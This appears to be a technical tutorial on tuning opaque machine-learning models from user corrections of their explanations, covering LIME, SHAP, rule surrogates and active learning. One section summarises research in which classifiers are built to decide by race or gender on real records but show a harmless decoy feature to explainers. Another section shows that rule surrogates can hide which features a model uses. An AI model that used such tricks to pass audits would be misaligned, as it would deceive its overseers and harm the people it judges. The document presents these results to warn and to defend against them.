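# Tuning a machine learning model from feedback on its explanations when its architecture is hidden

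## What a user can do without seeing inside the model

Explanation-based tuning corrects a machine learning model by correcting the reasons behind its predictions. A person looks at an explanation of why the model gave an answer, marks what is wrong with it, and has the model retrained on data that reflect the correction. The technique is of most interest when the model is opaque, meaning that the user either cannot inspect or cannot understand its architecture, weights and gradients. The architecture is the model's design, the weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the gradients measure how much an output or an error changes when an input or a weight changes slightly. Many users have an opaque model because they bought it, and others because they built a network too large to understand.

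Suppose a hospital buys a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to separate high-risk from low-risk pneumonia patients. The vendor lets the hospital submit patient records, read the results and order retraining, but gives it no other access to the model. Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a dangerous flaw in a real pneumonia model, and Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) retell the case in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The model predicted readmission from the records of people hospitalised with pneumonia, and it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, although pneumonia patients with asthma are at greater risk. Those patients had done well in the records because they received better care from the start. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have moved them down the list.

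### Levels of access

Query access is the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. In its narrowest form, the user sees only labels. Suppose the hospital submits one record twice, with asthma ticked and then without. If the answer is "low risk" both times, the hospital learns only that asthma did not change the label for this patient. It has to repeat the comparison over many patients and count how often the label changes. If ticking asthma turns 60 of 1,000 records from high risk to low and none the other way, asthma lowers the predicted risk. If the model also returns probabilities, a single pair of queries may be enough, because the user can see a fall from 0.31 to 0.22 even when the label stays the same.

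A user who cannot see inside the model can still use a model-agnostic explainer, a procedure that explains a model's predictions using only its inputs and outputs. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of one input. But querying the model doesn't change it, so the user can at most override its answers afterwards, for example with if-then rules.

To change the model, a user needs retraining access, which is the ability to have the model trained again on data the user has changed, without seeing how the training works. In a restricted version, the vendor adds the hospital's examples to a training set that the hospital never sees. The hospital can supply cases that contradict the faulty pattern, but it cannot delete or relabel the records that produced it. It also does not know how much its examples will count, because that depends on the size of the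 training set. For example, 500 new records are about 1% of a set of 50,000 but 0.1% of a set of 500,000.

A hospital that controls the whole training set does not face these limits. It can drop records, change one column throughout, or repeat examples to give them more weight. It can also train two versions that differ in a single respect and compare them. Research on black-box models may still assume this control. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) requires only "black-box access" to a learner and an explainer, but the learner includes a procedure that fits a new model to any labelled examples the user has assembled. The user therefore has access to the training data even though the inside of the model is hidden, which is much more access than most buyers of a finished product get.

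### Why correct labels may not be enough

Giving a classifier more correctly labeled examples can fail to correct it when the training data contain a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in those data but has no bearing on the right answer.

Ross and colleagues built a small dataset that isolates the problem. Its images measure five pixels by five, use four colours and fall into two classes. In every image of class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differ from one another. In class 2, neither condition holds. A model can therefore reach perfect accuracy by checking only the corners or only the three top-row pixels. If r₁ and r₂ are the two rules, then r₁(x) = r₂(x) = y for every labelled image (x, y), and ten thousand more images from the same source would not favour either rule. Someone has to make an image on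 which the rules disagree, such as one with matching corners and a repeated colour among the three top-row pixels, because the dataset contains none.

Which rule a model learns then depends on the learning algorithm. The neural network that Ross and colleagues trained learned the corner rule at every random restart. Teso and Kersting gave the same problem to a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary with the widest possible margin between two classes. Their version favoured rules with few terms, and it tended towards the top-row rule. Someone who cannot see the architecture has little basis for guessing which of two rules that fit equally well the model will learn.

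The damage appears once the spurious feature is no longer correlated with the true one. For a second test, Ross and colleagues added a four-by-four-pixel grey patch to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The patch's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y in the training images, so every 3 had a patch of shade 180, but it was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network on ordinary MNIST scored 98% and 96%, so a user comparing only training accuracy would have chosen the faulty model.

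A prediction is right for the wrong reasons when it is correct but depends on a spurious feature. Teso and Kersting distinguish this case from two others, one where the prediction and explanation are both correct, and one where the prediction is wrong and the remedy is a new label. In ordinary active learning, the learner picks examples and a person labels them, so the person can confirm a correct prediction but can't record that the reason for it was bad.

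A small study by Teso and Kersting suggests that explanations affect how users judge what a model has learned. It showed 17 students three training sessions for a classifier of tiny black-and-white images, with the same images, predictions and labels in each. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the correct rule. The share was 65% when highlighted pixels showed the system converging on that rule, and 12% when the highlights never converged. Since only the explanations varied, they accounted for the difference. However, the students judged the system without correcting it, and the 12% was only two people.

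The pneumonia records only partly resemble these constructed examples. The patients with asthma really had done well, so a clinician checking the labels would have found nothing to fix. Asthma is also relevant, since it raises the risk, but the model got the direction of the effect wrong. A user needs some way to say whether the error is in the label, the relevance of a feature, or the direction of its effect.

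### The five-step loop

An explanation correction is the user's statement of what in an explanation is wrong. The procedure for acting on one has the same outline whatever the model:

1. Explain. The user picks a prediction and runs an explainer on it. The result is often an attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the prediction. For a pneumonia patient it might put a high positive score on age and a negative one on asthma.
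2. Correct. Someone who knows the subject marks the fault. In their experiments Teso and Kersting asked only which features the explanation wrongly presents as relevant, but they note that a correction can also concern the direction of a feature's effect or its rank among the others.
3. Convert the correction into something that retraining can use. For an irrelevant feature this can be a counterexample, an added training example that varies the feature and keeps the label. If the hospital's model depended on the code of the admitting ward, the hospital could add copies of a record with other ward codes and the same outcome. Asthma needs different treatment, because copies with asthma switched on and off at random would teach the model that asthma makes no difference. Records of patients with asthma who received ordinary care would be better, if any exist.
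4. Retrain. The vendor fits a new model, and the user sees only its outputs.
5. Test whether the model changed as intended. Records set aside from the original data are a poor guide, because they contain the same misleading pattern; Ross and colleagues warn that accuracy on such a set may say little about accuracy elsewhere. The hospital needs cases in which asthma and good early care do not go together.

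Teso and Kersting's procedure repeats the cycle until it reaches the limit on questions or the model is good enough. The user decides whether the model is good enough, and if the model is opaque, they can judge this only from the fifth step.

### What hidden internals rule out

With full access to a neural network there is a more direct method, which skips the making of examples. Ross and colleagues record the user's corrections in a table A, where A_nd = 1 if feature d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. To the usual measure of error on the labels they add a penalty:

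$$
\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2}
$$

Here ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to class k for example n. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities would change if feature d changed slightly. This sensitivity adds to the quantity that training minimises only where A_nd is 1, so training pushes it towards zero there. The constant λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty, and Ross and colleagues advise choosing it so that the penalty and the label error are similar in size. When they marked the grey patches in all the training digits as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level of the same network on ordinary MNIST.

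The penalty requires a model with usable derivatives and some control over the training procedure. A user who gets probabilities can estimate the derivatives by nudging one feature at a time and observing the output, which takes one extra query per feature (784 for an MNIST image). That yields an explanation, but the user still can't add the penalty to the vendor's training run. A customer who sends data to a vendor also can't choose which examples go into each training batch, and that choice can reduce the number of corrections needed. On the colour images, Ross and colleagues needed corrections on roughly 1,000 examples to switch the network from the corners to the top row, but only 50 when they made sure that every small batch included corrected examples.

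Influence functions are unavailable for a similar reason. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, use them to estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Computing them requires gradients and products with second derivatives of the model's error. A user without that access could instead remove an example, retrain the model and compare predictions, but Koh and Liang call doing this for every example prohibitively slow. *Right for Better Reasons*, a successor to the gradient penalty, constrains influence functions instead of input gradients, so it needs at least as much access.

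*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, a survey by Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), shows how much of the field this closes off. Its table of methods has 22 entries, grouped below by where the correction enters.

| Where the correction enters | Entries | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| An added term in the training error | 10 | Control of the training procedure |
| The training data | 6 | Retraining access |
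| The output, after the prediction | 3 | Query access |
| The model's parameters or structure | 3 | Control of the model itself |

The hospital seems able to use nine of the entries without seeing inside the model. But two of the six that work through the data, HILDIF and CINCER, in practice need gradients too, because they use influence functions to find the training examples they show to the user.

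Losing the gradient penalty may matter less than this count suggests. Teso and Kersting compared the penalty with counterexamples on a version of the grey-patch test that used pictures of clothing. Without correction, their network scored 48% on the test images. Adding one counterexample per training image, with the patch randomised, raised this to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%. The gradient penalty reached 85%. The conditions were favourable because the experimenters knew where every patch was, corrected every image and, with five counterexamples per image, trained on six times the original data.

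A user who can't see inside a model also can't tell whether it is able to learn from a correction at all. On the colour images, counterexamples steered the support vector machine that favours few terms towards whichever rule Teso and Kersting selected, but had little effect on a standard support vector machine, which could keep using both rules. Both models would have accepted the same data without an error.

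### Origins

The practice of asking people for reasons as well as labels is older than explainers for opaque models. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with film reviews, and had an annotator highlight the phrases that justified calling each one positive or negative. From a review x they made contrast examples v by deleting one highlighted phrase at a time. They then required a support vector machine with weights w to be less sure of the contrast example, by a margin μ, which for a positive review means

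$$
w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu .
$$

With 1,600 training reviews, adding the annotators' reasons raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, and adding them to only half of the reviews raised it to 91.7%. In a separate timing study, highlighting roughly doubled annotation time for three of four annotators and more than quadrupled it for the other. The method can't be used unchanged on a model behind an interface, because the annotators never saw the model's own reasons and the constraint above acts on the internal feature vectors of a known learner.

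In explanatory debugging, a program shows users the reasons for its predictions and users correct those reasons. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of this approach with 77 participants. The program sorted messages about hockey and baseball with naive Bayes, a simple method that combines the evidence of separate words. For 40 participants, it displayed the words behind each prediction and let them add words, remove them or drag a bar to change a word's importance. The other 37 could only label messages. The classifiers were compared after half an hour using the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. They averaged 0.85 in the group that could adjust words and 0.77 in the label-only group, although the first group had labelled only 47 messages each, compared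 with 182.

The result reversed when Kulesza and colleagues recomputed the scores using every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. The people who had only labelled messages then scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. The messages were about sport, which made them quick to label, and they had no planted spurious feature. Under those conditions, plain labelling is a serious competitor to any scheme based on explanations.

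Users can drag a bar to change a word's weight only if the model has weights that correspond to words. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) dropped that requirement. They proposed explanatory interactive learning, a training loop in which the model explains its predictions and the user corrects both the predictions and the explanations. Their algorithm, CAIPI, turns these corrections into added training examples. They chose this method because it works with any model and any explainer, though they granted that techniques designed for a particular learner, such as the gradient penalty, may be more effective in practice.

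## Obtaining an explanation from queries alone and testing it

All model-agnostic explainers submit altered inputs to the model and summarise its outputs. They differ in which inputs they submit and how they summarise the outputs, and these choices affect which of the model's errors a user has a chance to correct.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one prediction at a time by fitting a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque model, in this case near a single input:

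1. Split the input into components that a person can recognise. In a text these are words. In an image they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The opaque model may represent the input in a completely different way.
2. Make altered copies by switching components off, which means deleting a word or greying out a superpixel. LIME chooses at random how many components to keep and which ones.
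3. Submit each copy and record the output. This is the probability of the class in question or, if the model returns only labels, a 1 or a 0.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original input.
5. Fit a linear surrogate to the outputs, using no more than K components. Each component's coefficient is its attribution score.

In symbols, the explanation of input x is the surrogate g that minimises

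$$
\sum_{(z,z')}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).
$$

Here f is the opaque model, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which components are on. σ determines how quickly the weight falls as the distance D grows. Ω(g) is infinite if g uses more than K components, which rules out such surrogates. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then computes their scores by least squares.

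Suppose the hospital's model gives a pneumonia patient a 0.60 probability of being at high risk. To keep the arithmetic short, the patient's record has only three components: low blood pressure, asthma and the code of the admitting ward. Switching a component off means blanking its entry. Three components give 2³ = 8 combinations, so the hospital can submit them all. The outputs below are invented.

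| Low blood pressure | Asthma | Ward code | Probability of high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0.10 |
| on | off | off | 0.40 |
| off | on | off | 0.06 |
| off | off | on | 0.20 |
| on | on | off | 0.30 |
| on | off | on | 0.60 |
| off | on | on | 0.14 |
| on | on | on | 0.60 |

If all eight queries have the same weight, the least-squares score of a component is the mean output with the component minus the mean output without it. This works because the other two components are on equally often in both groups, so their effects cancel. For low blood pressure the score is

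$$
\frac{0.40+0.30+0.60+0.60}{4}-\frac{0.10+0.06+0.20+0.14}{4}=0.475-0.125=0.35 .
$$

The same calculation gives 0.275 − 0.325 = −0.05 for asthma and 0.385 − 0.215 = 0.17 for the ward code. A clinician would object to both, since asthma should raise the risk and the ward should not affect it. But if the hospital had set K to 2, LIME would have dropped asthma, whose score is closest to zero, and the clinician would not have seen the error for asthma.

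Weighting queries by closeness changes the scores a little. If a query's weight halves with each component that is off, the scores become 0.38 for blood pressure, −0.04 for asthma and 0.21 for the ward code. Losing the probabilities distorts the scores more. If the model returned only "high risk" for outputs above 0.5 and "low risk" otherwise, two of the eight queries would count as 1, and the unweighted scores would be 0.5 for blood pressure, 0 for asthma and 0.5 for the ward code, so the effect of asthma would no longer be visible.

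Most inputs have too many components for a complete table, since 20 words allow more than a million combinations, so LIME uses a sample. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 samples took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 decision trees on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. A customer of a hosted model is more likely to be limited by the number of requests. At ten requests a second, 5,000 queries take over eight minutes.

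To check whether LIME identifies the features a model uses, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers of product reviews that relied on at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average, with 15,000 samples per explanation. A more complicated model may not be close to linear even near one input, and then no linear surrogate will fit well. The user can measure how far off the surrogate is using the queries already made. In the hospital's example, the unweighted surrogate predicts 0.535 for the full record, while the model returns 0.60.

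### Shapley values and rule surrogates

A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a player's share of what a group earns together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to define SHAP, a family of attribution methods in which the components are the players and the model's output is the sum to divide. For M components, the score of component i is

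$$
\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr],
$$

where S runs over every set of the other components and f(S) is the output when only those in S are on. Equivalently, one can switch the components on one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output changes when i comes on, and average the changes. For the hospital's record this gives 0.36 for blood pressure, −0.04 for asthma and 0.18 for the ward code.

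These scores add up to 0.50, the difference between the full record's 0.60 and the blank record's 0.10. The unweighted least-squares scores add up to 0.47, which doesn't correspond to anything in the table. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that always match the output in this way, give absent components a score of zero, and never fall when a model changes so that the component contributes more. With LIME, a user would normally correct an explanation by saying that a feature is irrelevant or has the wrong sign. Because Shapley values add up to the difference in output, the user can also object to an amount, for example that the ward code accounts for 0.18 of the 0.50.

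The exact calculation needs all 2^M combinations. To reduce the computation, Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP, which samples combinations and fits a weighted regression, as LIME does. It gives the most weight to copies with nearly everything on or nearly everything off. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had found that, for a non-linear decision tree, such a regression was much more accurate than averaging over sampled orderings. It also found that LIME's usual weights divide non-linear effects differently, so the two methods can give different explanations of the same model even with unlimited queries.

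SHAP also needs data, because "off" means that a value is unknown, and most models can't accept that. A common solution is to substitute the value from each record in a background set of real records and average the outputs. The scores then explain the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, as *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) describes. With 50 background records, 100 combinations take 5,000 queries.

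A rule surrogate imitates the model over all inputs instead of only near one. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built one with a method called MUSE. It collects conditions that occur often in a dataset, such as "age ≥ 50", and combines them into if-then rules nested two deep. It then selects a set of rules that agrees with the model's labels as often as possible while keeping the rules few, short and free of overlaps. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases on which it agrees with the model.

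A rule surrogate requires one query per record, and the model only has to return labels. Lakkaraju and Bastani had about 32,000 records of defendants and used 70% of them to build the rules. Doing the same with an opaque model would take about 22,000 queries, which is more than one LIME explanation needs but fewer than ten need, and the user can build new surrogates from the same labels. Feedback on a rule applies to a group of records. If the surrogate contains "if asthma and under 50, then low risk", a clinician can change the outcome or add a condition without going through patients one by one. With counterfactuals, the user instead judges an altered input.

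### Unstable explanations

LIME can return different explanations of the same prediction because it samples at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty. If the hospital could make only four of the eight queries, and drew the full record and the three copies with a single component on, the unweighted score for asthma would be (0.60 + 0.06)/2 − (0.40 + 0.20)/2 = +0.03. The other four queries would give (0.30 + 0.14)/2 − (0.10 + 0.60)/2 = −0.13. The first explanation would correctly show asthma raising the risk, and the second would show it lowering the risk, although the model is the same. The score for blood pressure would be 0.37 or 0.33, and the ward code would get 0.17 both times, so the instability mainly affects the feature with the small score.

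Teso and Kersting dealt with this by running LIME ten times on each prediction and keeping the components it identified most often. At 5,000 queries per run, one explanation takes 50,000 queries. Repetition reduces random error, but it can't remove an error that every run shares.

One such error comes from the way an image is divided. Ribeiro and colleagues allow any standard superpixel algorithm, and the choice limits what LIME can highlight. In Ross and colleagues' grey-patch digits, the patch on a 3 stands out from the black background, but the patch on a 9 has a shade of only 30, which is nearly black, so an algorithm that groups similar pixels could merge it with the background. LIME would then highlight the whole background, and the user would mark an area much larger than the patch. LIME also can't explain predictions based on a property of the whole image, because it only switches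 superpixels on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro.

Another shared error comes from the altered inputs. A photograph with grey holes, or a record with a blank ward code, may be unlike anything in the training data. Training does little to control a model's outputs on such inputs, but LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from those outputs.

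### Misleading explanations

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest vendor could exploit this weakness. Because LIME's altered copies are easy to tell apart from real records, they could build classifiers that decided by race or gender alone on realistic records but used a harmless feature on inputs that looked altered. Their three datasets covered 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants.

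With one harmless feature as the decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first for every held-out defendant and community and for 91% of the loan applicants. The attack was less effective against SHAP. It removed race from first place for all the communities and 84% of the defendants, and gender for 85% of the loan applicants. The classifiers built to deceive SHAP also matched the original biased ones on only 75% to 91% of held-out records, depending on the dataset, while those built to deceive LIME matched them on all. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. A user can also change race alone in a real record and compare the outputs. This comparison should be harder to evade because such a record looks much less artificial than a copy with every entry changed, but that is an inference from how the attack works, not a result that Slack and colleagues report.

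A surrogate can mislead without any unrealistic inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which features a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students most wanted it to use prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court, and to ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, and three rule surrogates for it. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

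| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the two wanted features only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each share comes from only about ten people, but the gap between 10% and 88% is large, and fidelity can't explain it. The surrogates could leave out race and gender because other features in the data are correlated with them. If two features always had the same value, a surrogate that used one would agree perfectly with a model that used the other. A user who corrected such a surrogate would be editing rules that the model doesn't follow.

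Finding a fault that nobody suspects is harder still. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a spurious feature to one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the feature moved more than 85% of eligible images into that class, and as normal if the share stayed below 10% for every feature and class. They then compared the explanations for the two kinds of model.

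Attributions could detect the feature when it was visible and the tester knew what to look for. They did worse with the blur, and they sometimes pointed to a spurious feature that a normal model was not using. If the inspected images did not contain the feature, no method could reliably distinguish a faulty model from a normal one. In a separate study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, no type of explanation helped those who had not been warned about possible spurious features. Among those who had been warned, only explanations based on named concepts helped, and only for visible features.

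All the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested need access to the model's internals, so the results don't directly apply to LIME or SHAP. But one of the problems clearly does apply to LIME, which can only switch off components that are present, so it can't score a hospital tag on an X-ray that doesn't have one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explainers may reveal unknown spurious features.

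Ribeiro and colleagues had obtained a more encouraging result with LIME. They trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow in the background and showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But snow is easy to see and name, and all the students had taken a course in machine learning. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, so part of the change may have come from the second look.

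### Rejecting poor explanations

In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) train a second model, REX, to withhold bad explanations. REX takes the attribution scores for a prediction and measurements of the explanation's faithfulness (how closely it matches what drives the output) and stability (how closely repeated explanations agree). It learns a quality score from examples labelled good or bad, and when the score is below a threshold, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction.

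Stradiotti and colleagues measured how often REX ranked a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, where guessing would score 0.5. On five datasets with simulated quality labels, REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99. They then had five people rate each Kernel SHAP explanation for 1,050 football shots, where the model predicted the probability of a goal. On these ratings, REX scored 0.64 and the next best method scored 0.53. Ranking explanations by the model's confidence scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

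The score of 0.64 is modest, and REX has a drawback for correcting models. It learns to reject explanations that people find implausible, as well as those that are unfaithful or unstable. But if a model depends on the ward code, a faithful explanation will look implausible to a clinician, who needs to see it to correct the model. A hospital that used REX for tuning would do better to train it only on faithfulness and stability and send the implausible explanations to its experts.

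### Testing an explanation before correcting it

The obvious way to measure faithfulness is to remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that the output may change either because an important feature is gone or because the input no longer resembles the training data. Retraining the model on the altered data avoids the second effect but can distort the results in other ways. When Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features and retrained, three established attribution methods appeared to do worse than removing features at random. The main reason was that features with negative scores stayed in the images and still carried information about the correct class.

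They got more sensible rankings by keeping the highest-scoring features instead of removing them. Even then, a method that did best on three small image collections was barely distinguishable from random on a larger network of a different type. Their experiments covered only explainers that use gradients. A user who can retrain the model could apply the same approach to LIME, but the approach needs an explanation for every training example, which means 250 million queries for 50,000 records at 5,000 queries each.

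Testing one explanation on one input is far cheaper. The following procedure works for any explainer, and also for an explanation that a language model writes about its own answer:

1. Repeat the explanation. Run it ten times with new random samples and keep the features that appear in most runs with the same sign. For an image, repeat it with a different division into superpixels too.
2. Submit the original input twice more. If the outputs differ, a change of that size means nothing.
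3. Alter the highlighted feature directly and leave everything else as it was. Use values that occur in real inputs, such as the codes of other wards instead of a blank, and try several.
4. Alter a feature that the explanation did not highlight, for comparison.
5. See whether the output moves more for the highlighted feature than for the other one.

Suppose changing the ward code to each of four others moves the patient's probability from 0.60 to between 0.29 and 0.36, while changing the day of admission leaves it between 0.59 and 0.61. The ward code has then passed the test, which takes about ten queries beyond those used for the repeated explanations. If the model returns only labels, the user needs a record close to the boundary between the classes, or has to make the same change across a whole test set.

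Asthma fails the test on this record. In the table of eight queries, switching it off leaves the output at 0.60, even though every method that used all eight probabilities gave it a negative score. Those scores come entirely from copies in which blood pressure or the ward code is blank. With the ward code off, switching off asthma raises the output from 0.30 to 0.40, so the fault exists but the ward code masks it on this record. The hospital should look for a patient from another ward whose record shows the asthma effect directly, and use that record for the correction.

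Changing a feature the model uses can also leave its prediction the same because another feature carries the same information. If a model accepts an image when either the corner pixels or the top-row pixels satisfy their rule, changing only the corners will not alter its decision on an image that satisfies both. The user should therefore change related features together before rejecting the explanation.

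Conversely, an explanation can miss a feature that affects the output. Cai and colleagues use the function (x₁ − x₂)² to criticise one gradient method. If both features go from 0 to 1, the output is 0 at the start and at the end. The gradient method gives both features a score of zero, as do Shapley values and unweighted LIME, yet changing either feature on its own moves the output from 0 to 1. A feature that an expert already suspects is therefore worth altering, even if no explanation has highlighted it.

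If the output stays the same after all these changes, the user should withhold the correction. Counterexamples based on it would train the model to ignore a feature that has no visible effect on its output, and the actual fault would remain after retraining.

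## Choosing which cases to show and asking people for corrections

A clinician may have time to study only 20 of the thousands of explanations a hospital could request. The choice of those 20 limits which faults the clinician can find. The way the hospital asks for feedback also limits how it can use the answers.

### Uncertainty sampling and its blind spot

Active learning usually relies on uncertainty sampling, which picks the inputs with the least certain predictions. With two classes, this means picking the unlabelled x with the smallest |p(x) − 0.5|, where p(x) is the predicted probability of one class. Teso and Kersting used such rules in their experiments with CAIPI, because a label near the boundary between the classes gives the learner a lot of information about where that boundary belongs. The rule needs probabilities, but a user who gets only predicted labels can approximate it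 by altering each record slightly and counting how often the predicted label changes, which takes many more queries.

Faults of the kind that explanations can expose often lie far from the boundary. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 unlabelled records, with these invented figures:

| Group | Records | Predicted probability of high risk | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, no asthma | 80 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 32 |
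| Asthma | 50 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 20 |
| All others | 870 | below 0.20 or above 0.80 | 28 |

Uncertainty sampling takes all 20 cases from the first group. None of those patients has asthma, so the explanations can't show the clinician how the model uses asthma in its predictions. The model predicts low risk for all 50 patients with asthma. It is wrong about 20 of them and right for the wrong reasons about the other 30. The clinician couldn't detect the faulty reasoning from the labels of those 30, because the labels match the predictions.

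A random sample of 20 does better, since it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one patient with asthma. Teso and Kersting suggest another option for future work, choosing cases by their explanations with SP-LIME, which looks for a small set of cases covering the features the model relies on most. But this requires an explanation for every candidate, so 1,000 records at 5,000 queries each would take five million queries.

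### Narrative bias

A user who sees a series of predictions and explanations forms an impression of the whole model from them. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, call the error in that impression narrative bias, and define it as

$$
\mathrm{NB}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(x_t)-R_T .
$$

Here x_t is the case shown at step t, L_t(x_t) is the loss (a measure of the model's error) on that case, and R_T is the average loss of the final model over all inputs. A negative value means that the chosen cases make the model look better than it is.

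In the hospital's example, the model gets about 8 of the 20 borderline cases wrong, so its average loss on them is 0.40 if each mistake has a loss of 1. Its average loss over all 1,000 records is 80/1,000 = 0.08. Assuming the model barely changes during the 20 steps, the bias is +0.32, so the clinician would think the model worse than it is. But if missing a high-risk patient with asthma has a loss of 25, the average loss over all records is (60 + 20 × 25)/1,000 = 0.56, and the bias is −0.16. Uncertainty sampling makes a model look better than it is only when its confident mistakes are common or serious enough to raise its average loss over all records above its average loss on the borderline cases.

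The experiments by Popordanoska and colleagues fit this pattern. On 12 of 15 standard datasets, uncertainty sampling made the classifier look worse than it was. They then planted confident mistakes by flipping the labels in 10 of 100 clusters of similar examples and giving those examples 25 times the weight. After that, uncertainty sampling made the classifier look better than it was on all 15 datasets. These results concern wrong predictions. The same argument applies to wrong explanations, but it is harder to test because few datasets record correct explanations.

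Their remedy is to let the user pick the cases with the help of a global explanation, in this case a rule surrogate:

1. Train the model on the current examples.
2. Fit a small set of rules to its predictions.
3. Show the user each rule together with the records it covers.
4. Ask for an example that a rule gets wrong, with the correct label.
5. Add the example to the training set and repeat.

In the hospital's case, a rule such as "if asthma, then low risk" would show the clinician all 50 records at once. The rule sets in the experiments usually had between 5 and 30 rules. One rule, from a hepatitis dataset, predicted death for patients aged 39 to 48 with a blood enzyme above a certain level, which a doctor could judge quickly. Popordanoska and colleagues say that giving the user rules would not be enough if the model still chose the cases, because it would still miss its confident mistakes.

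The method worked best on an artificial dataset built to contain such mistakes, with 100 red points in 25 separate clusters among 941 blue ones. Its F1 score there, averaged over 100 queries, was 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the best alternative. But it had the best or joint best score on only seven of the 15 standard datasets with planted mistakes, and on one it scored 0.77 against 0.85 for a form of active learning. Its large advantage in narrative bias also comes partly from how the simulated user chose cases. That user looked for mistakes, so on many datasets the model apparently failed on every case chosen, and someone who judged it by those cases alone would greatly underrate it.

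Correcting rules also has a limit that no amount of care by the user can remove. Let h be the opaque model and g its rule summary, and let h* be the ideal model and g* the summary of that. If L measures how often two of them disagree, then

$$
L(h,h^*)\le L(h,g)+L(g,g^*)+L(g^*,h^*)\le L(g,g^*)+2\rho ,
$$

where ρ is the largest disagreement between any model and its summary. If every summary matches its model on at least 95% of cases, ρ is at most 0.05. A user who has corrected the rules until they are identical to g* may therefore still have a model that is wrong on up to 10% of cases.

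Reading a full set of rules also takes more effort than checking one prediction. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest letting the model choose most cases and switching to the rules occasionally, or whenever the model's choices stop making much difference.

### What to ask for

Once a case is on the screen, the user can give feedback in several forms.

| Request | Effort | Information gained | Typical error |
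|---|---|---|---|
| Mark irrelevant parts | Low: the user checks a few highlighted parts | Which of the model's apparent reasons to remove | Marking a useful part because it looks odd |
| Mark relevant parts | Higher: the user reads the whole input | What should drive the answer, whether or not the model uses it | Stopping after the obvious parts |
| Edit a rule | High per rule, low per record covered | A correction for a whole group, including the direction of an effect | Choosing a poor threshold |
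| Accept or reject an altered input | Low | A yes or no about one change | Judging whether the input looks real instead of whether its label is right |
| Write a reason | High | Context and exceptions | Wording too vague to turn into data |

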